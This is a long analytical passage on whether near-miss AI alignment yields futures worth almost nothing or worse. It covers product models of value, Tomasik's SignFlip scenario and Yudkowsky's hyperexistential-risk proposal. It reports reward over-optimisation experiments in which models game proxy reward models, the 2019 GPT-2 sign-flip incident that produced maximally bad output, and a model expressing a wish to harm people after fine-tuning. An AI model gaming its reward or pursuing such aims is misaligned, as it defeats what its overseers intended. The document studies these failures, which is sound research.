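Each of Yudkowsky's examples removes a whole component of human value and gives the resulting mind permanent control of everything. We can learn less from them about a mind that has every component but weighs them slightly wrongly, or about one that has to share power. He says that the full defence of his claim relies on about three quarters of his earlier posts.

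The argument may also prove too much. People differ in how they weigh novelty, pleasure and truth. If every small difference in values became disastrous when those values were pursued hard enough, a future run by your neighbour could be almost worthless to you. Anyone who finds that hard to believe has reason to doubt either that every small difference matters so much or that people would pursue their values to such an extreme.

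### Value as a product of many factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion about futures with no rogue AI. In their examples, people live in abundance and get most of what they want, but still lose most of the value that was possible.

They first point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims didn't see that these things were wrong. A future society could have flaws that are just as hard to see. It might treat digital minds as property, so that vast numbers of them live much worse lives than they could have. If it gave them full voting rights instead, they might multiply until they outvoted everyone else, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

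A society might also fill the future with machines that feel constant bliss. This would waste nearly all of the future's potential value if knowledge and friendship matter in themselves, though a society full of striving and friendship might be the more wasteful one if only experience matters. Others might ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, or create endless copies of one excellent life when diversity was important. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that for many of these choices, no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. The people living with the result might be perfectly content, particularly if they can engineer their own preferences.

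Their toy model multiplies five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. To find the chance that a future is worth more than half of the maximum, take logarithms. The negative logarithm of each factor has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the sum of five of them has a gamma distribution. The product is above one half when this sum is below L = ln 2, or about 0.693, and the probability of that is

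1 − ½ × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6 + L⁴/24) ≈ 0.00075.

Only about 0.08% of futures, or one in 1,300, therefore pass that mark. This version of the model has a single peak, at zero, so it gives us reason to expect great futures to be rare but no reason to expect two clusters.

This result depends on multiplying the five factors. If value were their average instead, half of all futures would be worth more than half of the maximum. Which model is better depends on whether strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the future to a person whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression, and suggest that this person's wellbeing may be much closer to the median than to the best. This is plausible, but milder than Yudkowsky's claim, since few people would say a life with chronic pain is worth almost nothing.

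Even when the future's value is the product of several factors, it falls gradually near the target. With five factors at 0.98 each, the future is worth 0.90, and with five at 0.9 it is worth 0.59. Small errors destroy most of the value only when there are many of them. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, lists 13 issues that a society could get wrong. If each were a separate factor and a society scored 0.9 on all of them, its future would be worth only 0.25. The loss therefore depends heavily on the number of separate factors, which nobody knows.

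### When a product gives two peaks

The product model gives a distribution with two peaks if each factor is all or nothing. Suppose a society faces five decisions, gets each one right with probability 0.9, and loses everything if it gets any of them wrong. Then 59% of futures (0.9⁵) keep their full value and the other 41% are worth nothing.

| Chance of getting each decision right | 5 decisions | 20 decisions | 50 decisions |
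|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% keep full value | 82% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.0001% | Practically none |

Whether both peaks are large depends on how many decisions there are and how likely people are to get each one right. If that probability is 0.9, there are two substantial peaks with five decisions, but almost a single peak at zero with fifty.

The second peak also depends on how much value a wrong decision removes. If each mistake halves the value of the future instead of destroying it, and each of five decisions has a 0.9 chance of being right, then 59% of futures keep all their value, 33% keep half and 7% keep a quarter. The outcomes are spread across several levels of value, and 92% of futures are worth at least half of the maximum.

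These calculations assume that the factors are independent, but many probably share causes. A society that reasons well about digital minds is likely to reason well about population ethics too. Suppose that half of all possible societies have good judgement and get each decision right with probability 0.99, while the other half do so with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9. With five decisions, the share of futures that keep full value rises only from 59% to 65%, but with twenty it rises from 12% to 42%. The share rises because more of the failures fall on societies that would have lost everything anyway.

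A shared cause has an even larger effect on factors that vary continuously. If all five factors always took the same value, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance of a future worth more than half would rise from 0.08% to 13%. The distribution would still have only one peak, at zero. A second peak appears only if the shared cause comes in two distinct kinds. Suppose half of all societies make a serious effort to find out what is good and score between 0.95 and 1 on every factor, while the rest score anywhere from 0 to 1 on each factor independently. The first group's futures are all worth more than 0.77, and the second group's average 0.03. The two peaks come from the two kinds of society, and multiplying the factors only moves them further apart.

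On some moral views, small flaws remove much more value than they would if value were a product of several factors. Suppose that goods and bads each count only up to some limit, that these limits apply before the two are added together, and that one star system's worth of either gets at least halfway to its limit. Then a civilisation that spreads across 10²² star systems and puts one part in 10²² of its resources to bad use has a whole star system's worth of bads. It can achieve at most about half of the possible value, however good the rest is.

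If we instead subtract bads from goods before applying a limit, that civilisation is almost perfect. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that a future with a million galaxies of goods, a million galaxies of bads and one small utopia would then also count as mostly great. Others may find it just as strange that one bad star system in 10²² could remove half of the future's value, and see that as a reason to reject the first view.

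### Pursuing part of the target too well

The argument so far has assumed that the factors take their values by chance. A powerful agent that deliberately pursues four goods out of five could do worse than chance, because it has a reason to take resources from the fifth.

Suppose five goods each receive 20 units of resources, and value is the product of the five amounts, scaled so that this equal division is worth 1. An AI's designers forget the fifth good and give the AI the task of maximising the product of the other four. The AI moves resources from the fifth good to the others, divided equally among them.

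| Share of the fifth good's resources moved | AI's objective | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| All | 2.44 | 0 |

An optimiser does almost no harm here if it is weak, but destroys all the value if it is thorough. Someone who watched only the AI's objective would see steady progress throughout. But if value were the average of the five goods, the transfer would not reduce it, because the gains to the other four would exactly offset the loss of the fifth.

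Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a more general result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but the AI's objective depends on only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes, and the AI keeps changing the world to raise its objective. If this process settles down, every attribute the objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, however well the objective weights the attributes it includes.

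The theorem leaves open whether the future is then worthless, which depends on how bad the lowest level is and whether other goods can compensate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the person's overall utility falls without limit. They assume that the AI optimises indefinitely and that nobody revises its objective. They show that changing this setup can help. The AI's objective could take account of the whole state of the world, for instance by having the AI leave attributes it knows nothing about as they are. Or the person could keep updating the objective as they see what has gone wrong.

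### What happens when developers over-optimise a reward

Experiments with language models show the same pattern on a small scale. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a second model, called a reward model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer. The score is a proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

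It describes a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues that made this stage measurable. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, so they could always look up the true score. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the model moved away from its starting point. The gold score first rose, roughly with the square root of a standard measure of that movement (the KL divergence), and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one that the proxy liked best, the gold score was close to

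d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence and α and β are constants. This peaks at d = α/2β and is back to zero at twice that distance, so a developer who goes twice as far as the best stopping point loses the whole improvement.

Checklists written in advance can cause the same problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a checklist of criteria to train models on medical answers, then tested them on a separate set of hard medical questions. The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the proxy climbed to 72%. The final gap of 44 points implies a true score of about 28%, only a tenth below the peak. On scientific questions the true score fell by 22 points.

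A legal-reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) did much worse. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points during training. It got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and got only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also grew longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, its accuracy on a smaller test fell from 50% to 33% within 30 steps, although the model had barely changed by the divergence measure.

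The true score doesn't always follow the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes cases in which it rises steadily, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers. A proxy that scores every answer ten points too high has a large average error, but it still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the top one does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy overrates the particular answers that optimisation finds, so even a small average error can be ruinous.

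Updating the proxy also helps, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would suggest. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Gao and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation, though each round helped less than the last.

These experiments are good evidence that optimising hard for a flawed proxy can undo real progress. They are weaker evidence that an almost-right future would be worth almost nothing, since several of the losses were modest and developers could have avoided them by stopping earlier. But the researchers knew when to stop only because they had a second, better measure to compare with the proxy, and nobody has such a measure for the value of the long-run future.

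### How fragile is value really?

The AI researcher Katja Grace doubts that small errors would remove so much of the future's value. She points out that in the usual examples, someone writes down a description of value and forgets something as basic as consciousness, which is like describing a human face and forgetting the nostrils. Machine-learning systems that learn faces from examples don't make that kind of mistake, and their picture of a face is imperfect but still very face-like. A system that learned what human flourishing looks like from many examples might likewise capture it much more closely than any written description.

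In terms of the product model, Grace expects an AI to score slightly below 1 on every factor, while Yudkowsky worries that it might score 0 on one of them. If there are only a few factors, the errors Grace expects would remove little of the future's value.

One reply is that a face generator only has to produce a typical face. If someone searches for the image that a classifier rates as most face-like, the result can look like noise to a person. An AI that searched for the best possible future by its own standards might find something just as strange. Grace's defenders can answer that nobody has to use AI in this way, since a system that proposes the kinds of plans good people typically make is more like the face generator. So the dispute is partly about how hard future systems will search for extremes.

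It is also unclear what counts as a small error, because a neural network might represent two futures as nearly the same when a person would find them completely different. People can check whether a system has learned what a face looks like by looking at its output, but they have no comparable way to check what it has learned about a good civilisation, partly because they don't agree on what one would be.

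Language models have made the optimistic side of this argument more persuasive. Current models can usually tell what people would find cruel, boring or unfair, even in cases nobody specified for them. This counts against the fear that human values are too complicated for a machine to learn. But a model can know what people value without acting on it, and its knowledge would offer little reassurance if further training could change its behaviour as much as it did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments.

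Grace also objects that people may have time to fix mistakes. The fragility argument tends to assume that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps the same values forever. If AI instead gains influence over time in a world that people can still change, the outcome depends on whether they correct its flaws faster than its influence grows. Many companies, politicians and other agents already have aims that differ from the public's, and laws and social pressure keep them roughly in check. Grace thinks it isn't obvious that imperfect AI would be worse.

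Flaws can be corrected only until lock-in, after which any that remain are permanent. Grace suggests that by then AI could be aligned well enough for us to recognise the result as a wondrous utopia, though not the best we could have imagined. Moorhouse and MacAskill could accept this forecast and still score that utopia near zero.

A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* argued that if well-intentioned people end up controlling advanced AI, they can take their time over the hard moral questions, so we don't need to answer them now. This works for questions that can wait. But the first settlers in space might claim nearly all the resources that civilisation will ever have, and Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that the first people able to lock in their values will do so before reflecting on them.

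### Designs that tolerate error

If the danger comes from extreme optimisation of a slightly wrong objective, developers could build systems that optimise less. One proposal is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best few per cent of ordinary options instead of choosing the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a sensible person might suggest any of a million plans, and one of them would be a disaster but scores highest because of a flaw in the objective. A maximiser always chooses that plan, while a quantiliser that picks at random from the top 1% chooses it one time in 10,000. The exact form of the flaw hardly matters, because the quantiliser never searches beyond plans that people would normally consider.

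Even with this protection, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% if the system makes 10,000 such choices. The protection also rules out plans better than any people would think of, so a developer in a race with others would be tempted to turn it off. And someone who wants a near-best future might eventually have to search for unusual plans.

Christiano's corrigible AI tolerates error in a different way, because people continue to steer it. If this works, a small error in the AI's values does much less harm. Most of the remaining errors are then those of the people in charge, and Moorhouse and MacAskill see most of the difficulty there.

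### The ship and the island

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a near-best future to an uninhabited island. An expedition is more likely to reach the island if it is large and close, if the crew navigates well, or if they can send out several smaller boats. They argue that only a narrow range of futures is near-best, so society probably won't reach one unless someone aims for it.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, from April 2026, a reader instead compared society to a ship already drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. The reader thought the priority should be to improve the ship so that it moves reliably towards better regions. The reader agreed that the island is small, but argued that since Moorhouse and MacAskill are themselves pessimistic about reaching it, both approaches will probably miss it, and only improving the ship would reliably make things better along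 the way.

Moorhouse accepted several criticisms of the island image. It leaves out how well life goes on board, both before the ship arrives and if it never does. Possible futures may not divide neatly into an island of success and a sea of failure, and the value of the voyage might depend on the route. He also agreed that the plan with the best chance of a great future could be worse overall than a more modest one. For example, such a plan might involve concentrating power in a few people and hoping they use it well.

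Suppose that a modest plan of steady improvement is certain to produce a future worth 0.10, while a bolder plan produces one worth 0.9 if it succeeds and 0.02 if it fails. The bolder plan has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above about 9%. At 5%, it still offers the better chance of a near-best future, but its expected value is only 0.064. As Moorhouse noted, even the plan with the highest expected value might not be the right one to choose.

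Moorhouse hoped the two approaches would mostly lead to the same recommendations in practice, since extreme concentration of power looks bad under both. The reader thought they could conflict more often and pointed to *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. Gaus describes a choice in which the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the ideal, so a society that keeps making the nearest improvement moves further from the best outcome it could have reached.

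## When falling just short is worse than missing widely

A future can lose most of its possible value without harming anyone. A second, more alarming claim about near misses is that an AI aimed almost correctly at human values could produce a worse future than an AI whose aims have nothing to do with people. The usual example of the latter is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would probably kill everyone for the raw materials, and the resulting future would score about 0 on the scale where 1 is the best feasible future. An AI that tried to create happy people and got it slightly wrong could fill the universe with miserable ones, and that future would score below 0.

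If this is right, then as an AI's aims get closer to ours, value starts near zero, falls below zero once the AI begins to care about minds like ours, and climbs to 1 only as the last differences disappear. A forecast could then have a third cluster, below the two in Dichotomy.

Brian Tomasik sets out the claim in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses "near miss" for cases where people narrowly miss their target and cause great harm by coming so close, whereas in accident reports the term means an incident that harmed nobody but easily could have. He gives the example of a Buddhist tradition of freeing doomed animals, which has become a trade. Because some people care enough about animals to pay to release them, hunters trap birds to sell to them, then often trap the same birds again.

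### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

Tomasik's first case, SignFlip, is a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic. An AI contains a perfect utility function for humanity, a rule V that scores every outcome by how good it is. People tell the AI to maximise V, but a cosmic ray hits the computer's memory and changes the sign, so the AI maximises −V instead. It then spreads through every galaxy it can reach and creates the worst possible outcome by human standards.

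Error-correcting memory would deal with the cosmic ray. Tomasik worries slightly more about human slips, though separate teams could check each other's work. In 2016 an aide asked the IT staff of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign about a suspicious email to its chairman, John Podesta. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", but later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account, which either a correct reply or an unintelligible one would have prevented.

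SignFlip is a near miss only in the sense that a tiny change to the design produces it. The resulting AI's goals are as far from human values as possible. An AI that gave happiness 5% too much weight would be a near miss in both its design and its goals, and nothing in SignFlip suggests that this AI would do great harm.

In the second case, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can. Its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it makes suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Their suffering is much less concentrated than in SignFlip, where the AI searches for the arrangement of matter that contains the most torment and uses all its resources to produce it. Even if suffering were only a thousandth as dense in MisconfiguredMinds, a universe full of such minds could contain far more of it than all of history so far.

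The second error also seems easier to catch. Someone could ask the first few minds how they felt, and the mistake would spread across the universe only if nobody asked or the AI ignored the answer.

Tomasik points out that the safest values to give an AI depend on which error occurs:

| What the AI's values count | Result in SignFlip | Result in MisconfiguredMinds |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and suffering | As much suffering as possible | Vast numbers of unhappy minds |
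| Only suffering | As much suffering as possible | No attempt to fill the universe with minds |
| Only happiness | No happiness, but no drive to create suffering | Vast numbers of unhappy minds |

### A chance of one in a million

Tomasik uses SignFlip to question whether people who want to reduce suffering should try to give an AI that aim. Let q be the suffering in the default future, as a share of the most that could exist, and let p be the chance that the attempt ends in SignFlip. If the attempt works, suffering falls to zero at best. If it fails, suffering reaches its maximum, which counts as 1. Expected suffering is therefore

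p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

with the attempt, and q without it. Tomasik supposes that the default future holds a millionth of the possible suffering. The attempt then does more harm than good if the chance of SignFlip is above one in a million.

More generally, if success removes a share s of the default suffering and failure produces a share m of the maximum, the dividing point is close to s × q/m.

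| Assumption | Chance of failure above which the attempt does net harm |
|---|---|
| Tomasik's figures | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| The default future holds a thousandth of the possible suffering | 1 in 1,000 |
| Success removes only a tenth of the default suffering | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Failure produces only a thousandth of the possible suffering | 1 in 1,000 |

The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration, not an estimate, and Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic. There is also no way to check that the real chance of failure is low enough. Showing with 95% confidence that a fault occurs less than once in a million attempts takes about three million attempts without a fault, and nobody can run that many trials with superintelligent AIs.

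The dividing point stays the same even if a single campaigner has almost no influence on an AI's values, because having less influence reduces the expected benefit and the expected harm in the same proportion.

The result depends much more on the moral view. For someone who also values happiness, success is worth 1, a universe of paperclips about 0, and the worst future some negative number −w. Trying to align the AI is then better than accepting the paperclips if (1 − p) − p × w is above 0, which means that p, the chance of SignFlip, must be below 1/(1 + w). If the worst future is as bad as the best one is good, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance below 50%. The threshold returns to one in a million only if the worst future is about a million times as bad as the best one is good.

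SignFlip also requires the AI to have an extremely accurate description of human values. Just as an AI that pursues a flawed description of the good may miss the best futures, an AI that reverses a flawed description may miss the worst ones. It might produce something that scores terribly by that description but that people would find meaningless. This makes the worst possible outcome much less likely, though a rough description of suffering might be enough to produce a great deal of it.

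Tomasik suspects that concern about suffering does a lot of good, at least among those who can research these questions. He is less sure that anyone should write it explicitly into an AI's goals.

### The sign error of 2019

Something like SignFlip has already happened in a language model, on a very small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe how they trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. A reward model learned from people's choices of the best of four continuations, and training then aimed to maximise

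R = r − β · log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The second term is a penalty, with weight β, that stops the model from drifting away from natural language.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two changes together left the pull towards natural language intact. In effect, training maximised

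−r − β · log(π/ρ).

Training therefore pushed the model towards the fluent English that people would rate lowest. The raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only when training had finished. They called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

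OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the same account and the same remedy. Any worker in a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling an Andon cord, and a similar mechanism could have let anyone rating the text stop the training.

*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Writer, calls the result an "evil AI", which makes the incident sound more like SignFlip than it was. The model added 24 tokens (words or parts of words) to each passage and had no plans for the world. Its output was the worst possible only by the standard of one set of instructions, and anyone who read a few lines could tell something had gone wrong. A single incident also can't show how often such errors happen or how many of them people catch in time.

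But it shows that a competent team can reverse an AI's aim without reducing its skill. The model stayed fluent because it had learned fluency in earlier training, and the penalty preserved it. Any future system that gets its abilities from one stage of training and its aims from another could in principle fail in the same way. A more capable system might also hide the fault, whereas GPT-2 displayed it in every sample.

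A reward model's preferences can also reverse without a coding error. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training on 1,000 deliberately harmful preferences from one subject area inverted a leading reward model's preferences in seven others. Ordinary mistakes in human feedback are less dangerous, although Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe flipped preferences as ubiquitous. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the average signal is 80% as strong as it should be but still points in the right direction. It reverses only when more than half the labels are wrong. This could happen for one kind of case, even with a low overall error rate, if the mistakes were concentrated there.

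### Does alignment work raise or lower the risk?

Tomasik plots the risk of a near miss against the amount of alignment research. He assumes that with no research, the AI's aims have nothing to do with human values, so the risk is close to zero. As research increases, the risk rises to a peak, then falls to zero when research is perfect and the AI is fully aligned. He compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, where a tax raises no revenue at a rate of 0% or 100% and the most somewhere in between.

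The effect of further work depends on which side of the peak we are on. The risk is the probability that the AI aims at something like human values, multiplied by the probability that such an AI makes a disastrous slip. Suppose that more research raises the first from 20% to 30% and lowers the second from 50% to 45%. The risk then rises from 10% to 13.5%. If research instead raises the first from 90% to 95% and lowers the second from 10% to 9%, the risk falls from 9% to about 8.6%. We are past the peak if further work reduces the chance of a slip by a larger proportion than it increases the chance that the AI aims at something like human values.

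No one has measured either probability, but how AI systems fail gives some clues. If most failures had nothing to do with people, as with the paperclips, we would probably be on the rising side. If systems mostly understood human concerns but misapplied or reversed them, the first probability would already be high, and further work would mainly reduce slips. GPT-4o failed in this second way when it expressed a wish to harm people after being trained on insecure code.

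AI companies also train their models on human writing and judgements for commercial reasons, so even without dedicated alignment research, their systems might be less alien than Tomasik assumes. This suggests that we have already moved some way to the right on his curve. But we may not have passed the peak, so research that turned a model's knowledge of human values into aims could still increase the risk.

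The curve covers only the risk from near misses, not suffering from other causes or the benefits of alignment, which are enormous on many moral views. Tomasik thinks people who worry about near misses can probably do more by studying how to avoid them than by pushing for more or less alignment research in general.

### Separation from hyperexistential risk

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a wiki entry last updated in 2017, Yudkowsky proposes a way to avoid near misses. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome is worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that designers should keep their system so different from any such AI that no small fault could turn it into one. An AI that contains a full description of human values fails this test, because changing one sign makes it pursue the worst outcome. An extortionist could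 also use the description to find the most effective threat against the AI.

Yudkowsky first considers a decoy, though he expects it to fail. Designers could add a term to the AI's goals that ranks something harmless as the worst possible event, such as writing a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign then flipped, the AI would cover the universe in paper, which is no worse than paperclips. Extortionists would likewise threaten only to write the string. But a clever AI would realise that nobody would write the string if its own goals didn't mention it, so it would leave the term out when it built a successor. An event that would happen occasionally anyway might work better, provided the AI spent only a little effort on preventing it.

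His preferred solution is to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved. People who labelled examples for it would give death and fates worse than death the same label, "bad". Reversing the AI's goals would then not lead it to seek anything worse than death, because those goals would not distinguish such fates from death.

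This can be reconciled with his view that a good future requires an AI with human values in full detail, if the limited AI comes first and helps people reach a safer position before anyone builds one with those values. He thinks the extra distance is worthwhile because only a narrow range of designs would lead to fates worse than death, and designers can stay well away from that range. Ordinary catastrophes are much harder to avoid this way, since any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it.

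In the comments on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a copy of the same entry, one reader objected that such an AI would be indifferent between death and something worse, so it might choose the worse one if it had to pick. It would also refuse to let a dying patient in agony die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, because finding out whether someone values freedom from pain means comparing it with being in pain.

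Language models strengthen the second objection, because they learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of terrible suffering. Designers can hardly keep this knowledge out of the models. They may still be able to keep it out of the part of the system that sets its goals, but they would have to understand the system well enough to tell that part from the rest.

### Are near misses worse overall?

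Tomasik says he doesn't know enough to have a firm opinion on whether near misses would cause more suffering in total than AIs with alien aims. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand people well enough to avoid causing the worst kinds of agony. A paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid causing it, and might simulate suffering creatures if the calculations were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what makes a being conscious, and so create far fewer minds that can suffer. But outcomes like SignFlip could be terrible enough to make near misses worse overall, even if such outcomes are very unlikely.

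Commenters on the forum post *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future* disagreed about whether we should expect alignment to have succeeded if humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI. One thought that if people survived, the most likely outcome was a near miss with a great deal of suffering. A sceptic replied that failed alignment usually leaves no people at all, because an AI that pursues a crude substitute for what we want, such as keeping its reward signal switched on, has no reason to preserve anything as complicated as a person. On the sceptic's view, survival would be strong evidence that alignment had worked.

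The sceptic appealed to Bayes' theorem. Let a be the chance of full alignment, and s the chance that people survive if alignment fails. If people always survive under full alignment, then

P(misaligned, given survival) = (1 − a)s / [a + (1 − a)s].

| Chance of full alignment | If 1% of failures leave survivors | If 10% do | If 50% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| 10% | 8% | 47% | 82% |
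| 1% | 50% | 91% | 98% |

The sceptic was right that survival makes alignment more likely in every cell of the table, but often it is still not likely enough. According to one reply, full alignment is extremely unlikely, and there is plenty of room for partial failures that keep people alive. This view corresponds to the lower right of the table. It implies that the futures closest to full alignment are ones in which people survive without something essential, and that missing one or two aspects of human value is enough to make life bad.

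That last step needs its own argument, because under the formula, every imperfect AI that leaves survivors is a failure, even one that gives people pleasant lives but wastes most of the universe. Survivors should expect lives worse than death only if most partial failures are harmful and not just wasteful, and nobody in the exchange gave evidence that they are.

Human extinction wouldn't rule out suffering either. The post's author suggested that AIs competing for resources after humans died out might have experiences that matter morally. Another commenter doubted that such minds would arise unless someone aimed to create them. If they did arise, even an AI with no interest in people could bring about a future worse than an empty universe.

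## Arguments that futures gather near the best or near zero

Defenders of Dichotomy have to show that a fair share of likely futures come close to the best and that nearly all the others achieve almost nothing. In a 2022 forum thread, *How binary is longterm value?*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed readers to his own short argument that value is binary. He gives substantial probability both to futures worth at least 99% of the best and to futures worth between −1% and 1% of it, and little to anything else.

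### Aiming at the good, or missing it

Stein-Perlman assumes that once a civilisation has developed nearly all the technology it ever could, value grows roughly in line with the resources the civilisation uses. He accepts that people will reject his conclusion if they think goods spread across the universe are not vastly better than goods on Earth, as anyone who places common-sense utopia near the top of the scale does.

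He also assumes that successful civilisations all build superintelligence, perfect their technology, work out what is good and then optimise for it. He doesn't claim to know whether the result would be many small minds, a few enormous ones or something stranger. But he expects these civilisations to have nearly the same technology, moral conclusions and resources, and so to produce nearly the same value. Charlie Guthmann, who replied in the thread, thought that even if there are moral facts, most societies with advanced AI would not agree on them. The 99% mark also leaves little room for mistakes, especially if value is several factors multiplied together.

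Stein-Perlman says his boldest premise is that a civilisation which doesn't aim at the good will produce almost none of it. He thinks that as technology improves, an efficient way of making one thing makes very little of anything else. A modern field, for example, yields far more cattle fodder than an old hay meadow but has hardly any of the meadow's wild flowers.

Some goods might be exceptions, because almost everyone would produce them as a means to something else. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists knowledge, complex life, feats of engineering and the satisfaction of preferences. But people usually produce less of a thing if they want it only as a means. Someone who wants as many books as possible will own far more than someone who just finds it useful to be well read.

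Self-interest might also create some value. Few people have tried to make the whole world rich, but trade between people seeking their own wealth has made it much richer. However, self-interested people have little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and they might create digital servants with bad lives. Even if a mostly great future does require someone to aim at it, as Forethought argues, that isn't enough to support Stein-Perlman's view. If the by-products of other aims were worth 5% of the best future, his lower cluster would fall outside the range he gave it.

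His last premise is that nobody will split resources between the good and other things. If an agent values several things, each in proportion to its quantity, it does best by spending nearly everything on whichever gives the most value per unit of resources. A bargain between agents with different aims could produce a mixture, but he expects either a single dominant power or several that share values. He also cannot imagine a future optimised for bad things, though a sign error like the one in SignFlip could produce one. He admits that he is arguing from what he struggles to imagine, and asks readers to suggest futures he has missed.

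### Value across many orders of magnitude

One reader replied that futures worth between 1% and 99% of the best were perhaps ten times as likely as futures above 99%, but later put them at less than a tenth as likely. Possible futures differ in value by dozens of orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and a future worth 1% of the best is only two orders of magnitude below it.

A contributor to *How binary is longterm value?* made a similar argument using a forecast of the world economy's highest annual output over the next billion years. The forecast puts a lot of probability near 10⁴² trillion dollars, a lot below 10¹⁵ trillion, and much less in between. The contributor challenged anyone who disagreed to draw a plausible forecast with a different shape. Another reader suggested a lognormal curve with a median near 10¹⁵ trillion and a 5% chance of exceeding 10⁴² trillion.

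If 10⁴² trillion is the most that is physically possible, this curve has one peak or two depending on how the forecaster applies that limit. If every economy that would have grown past the limit stops there instead, 5% of futures are at the limit, 1.4% are between 1% of it and the limit, and 93.6% are below 1% of it. But if the forecaster cuts off the top of the curve, as the reader proposed, about 98.5% of futures are below 1% of the limit and almost none are near it. So a huge range of magnitudes can explain a peak at zero and an empty middle, but a peak at the top requires some reason for futures to reach the limit and stop there.

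Physical limits on growth could be such a reason for the size of the economy. This doesn't carry over to value, since an economy could reach its maximum size while producing nothing worthwhile. The contributor converted output into happy lives by assuming that today's ratio between them will hold, and called this assumption highly dubious.

### Civilisations that keep improving

Bostrom suggested a reason for futures to gather near the best in an email, which Beckstead published with his permission in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). Bostrom wrote that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track", meaning that they would get ever closer to it. *Beyond Existential Risk* interprets this to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. The threshold equation behaves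 this way if the threshold is very low. Beckstead agreed that a key question was whether advanced civilisations have many possible stable end states or naturally approach something close to the best.

People might converge because they work out what is right and act on it, or because cultural evolution favours one kind of society. The societies that spread most successfully need not be the best ones, so cultural evolution could make the surviving futures similar in value whether they are worth 90% of the best future or 2%. MacAskill and Assadi also expect future people to understand these evolutionary pressures well enough to coordinate against them.

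An immortal dictator would face no competition, but convergence would still require the dictator to discover what is good and want to bring it about. A dictator might discover what is good and not care. Even if moral beliefs do motivate people, a dictator who liked their present aims could avoid any argument that might change them. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of its essay still thought a dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future.

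### What people do with enormous wealth

A more precise argument for convergence starts from how people spend money as they get richer. Suppose that a person's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral aims. The function f is strictly concave, which means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, while g is close to a straight line. Economists call such preferences quasilinear.

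For example, suppose a person's utility is U = 1,000,000 × ln x + y, where x is the number of dollars she spends on herself and y is the number she spends on moral aims. Another dollar spent on herself adds about 1,000,000/x to U, while another dollar spent on moral aims always adds 1. She therefore spends her first million dollars on herself and everything after that on moral aims.

| Her resources | Spent on herself | Spent on moral aims | Moral share |
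|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $1 million | $999 million | 99.9% |

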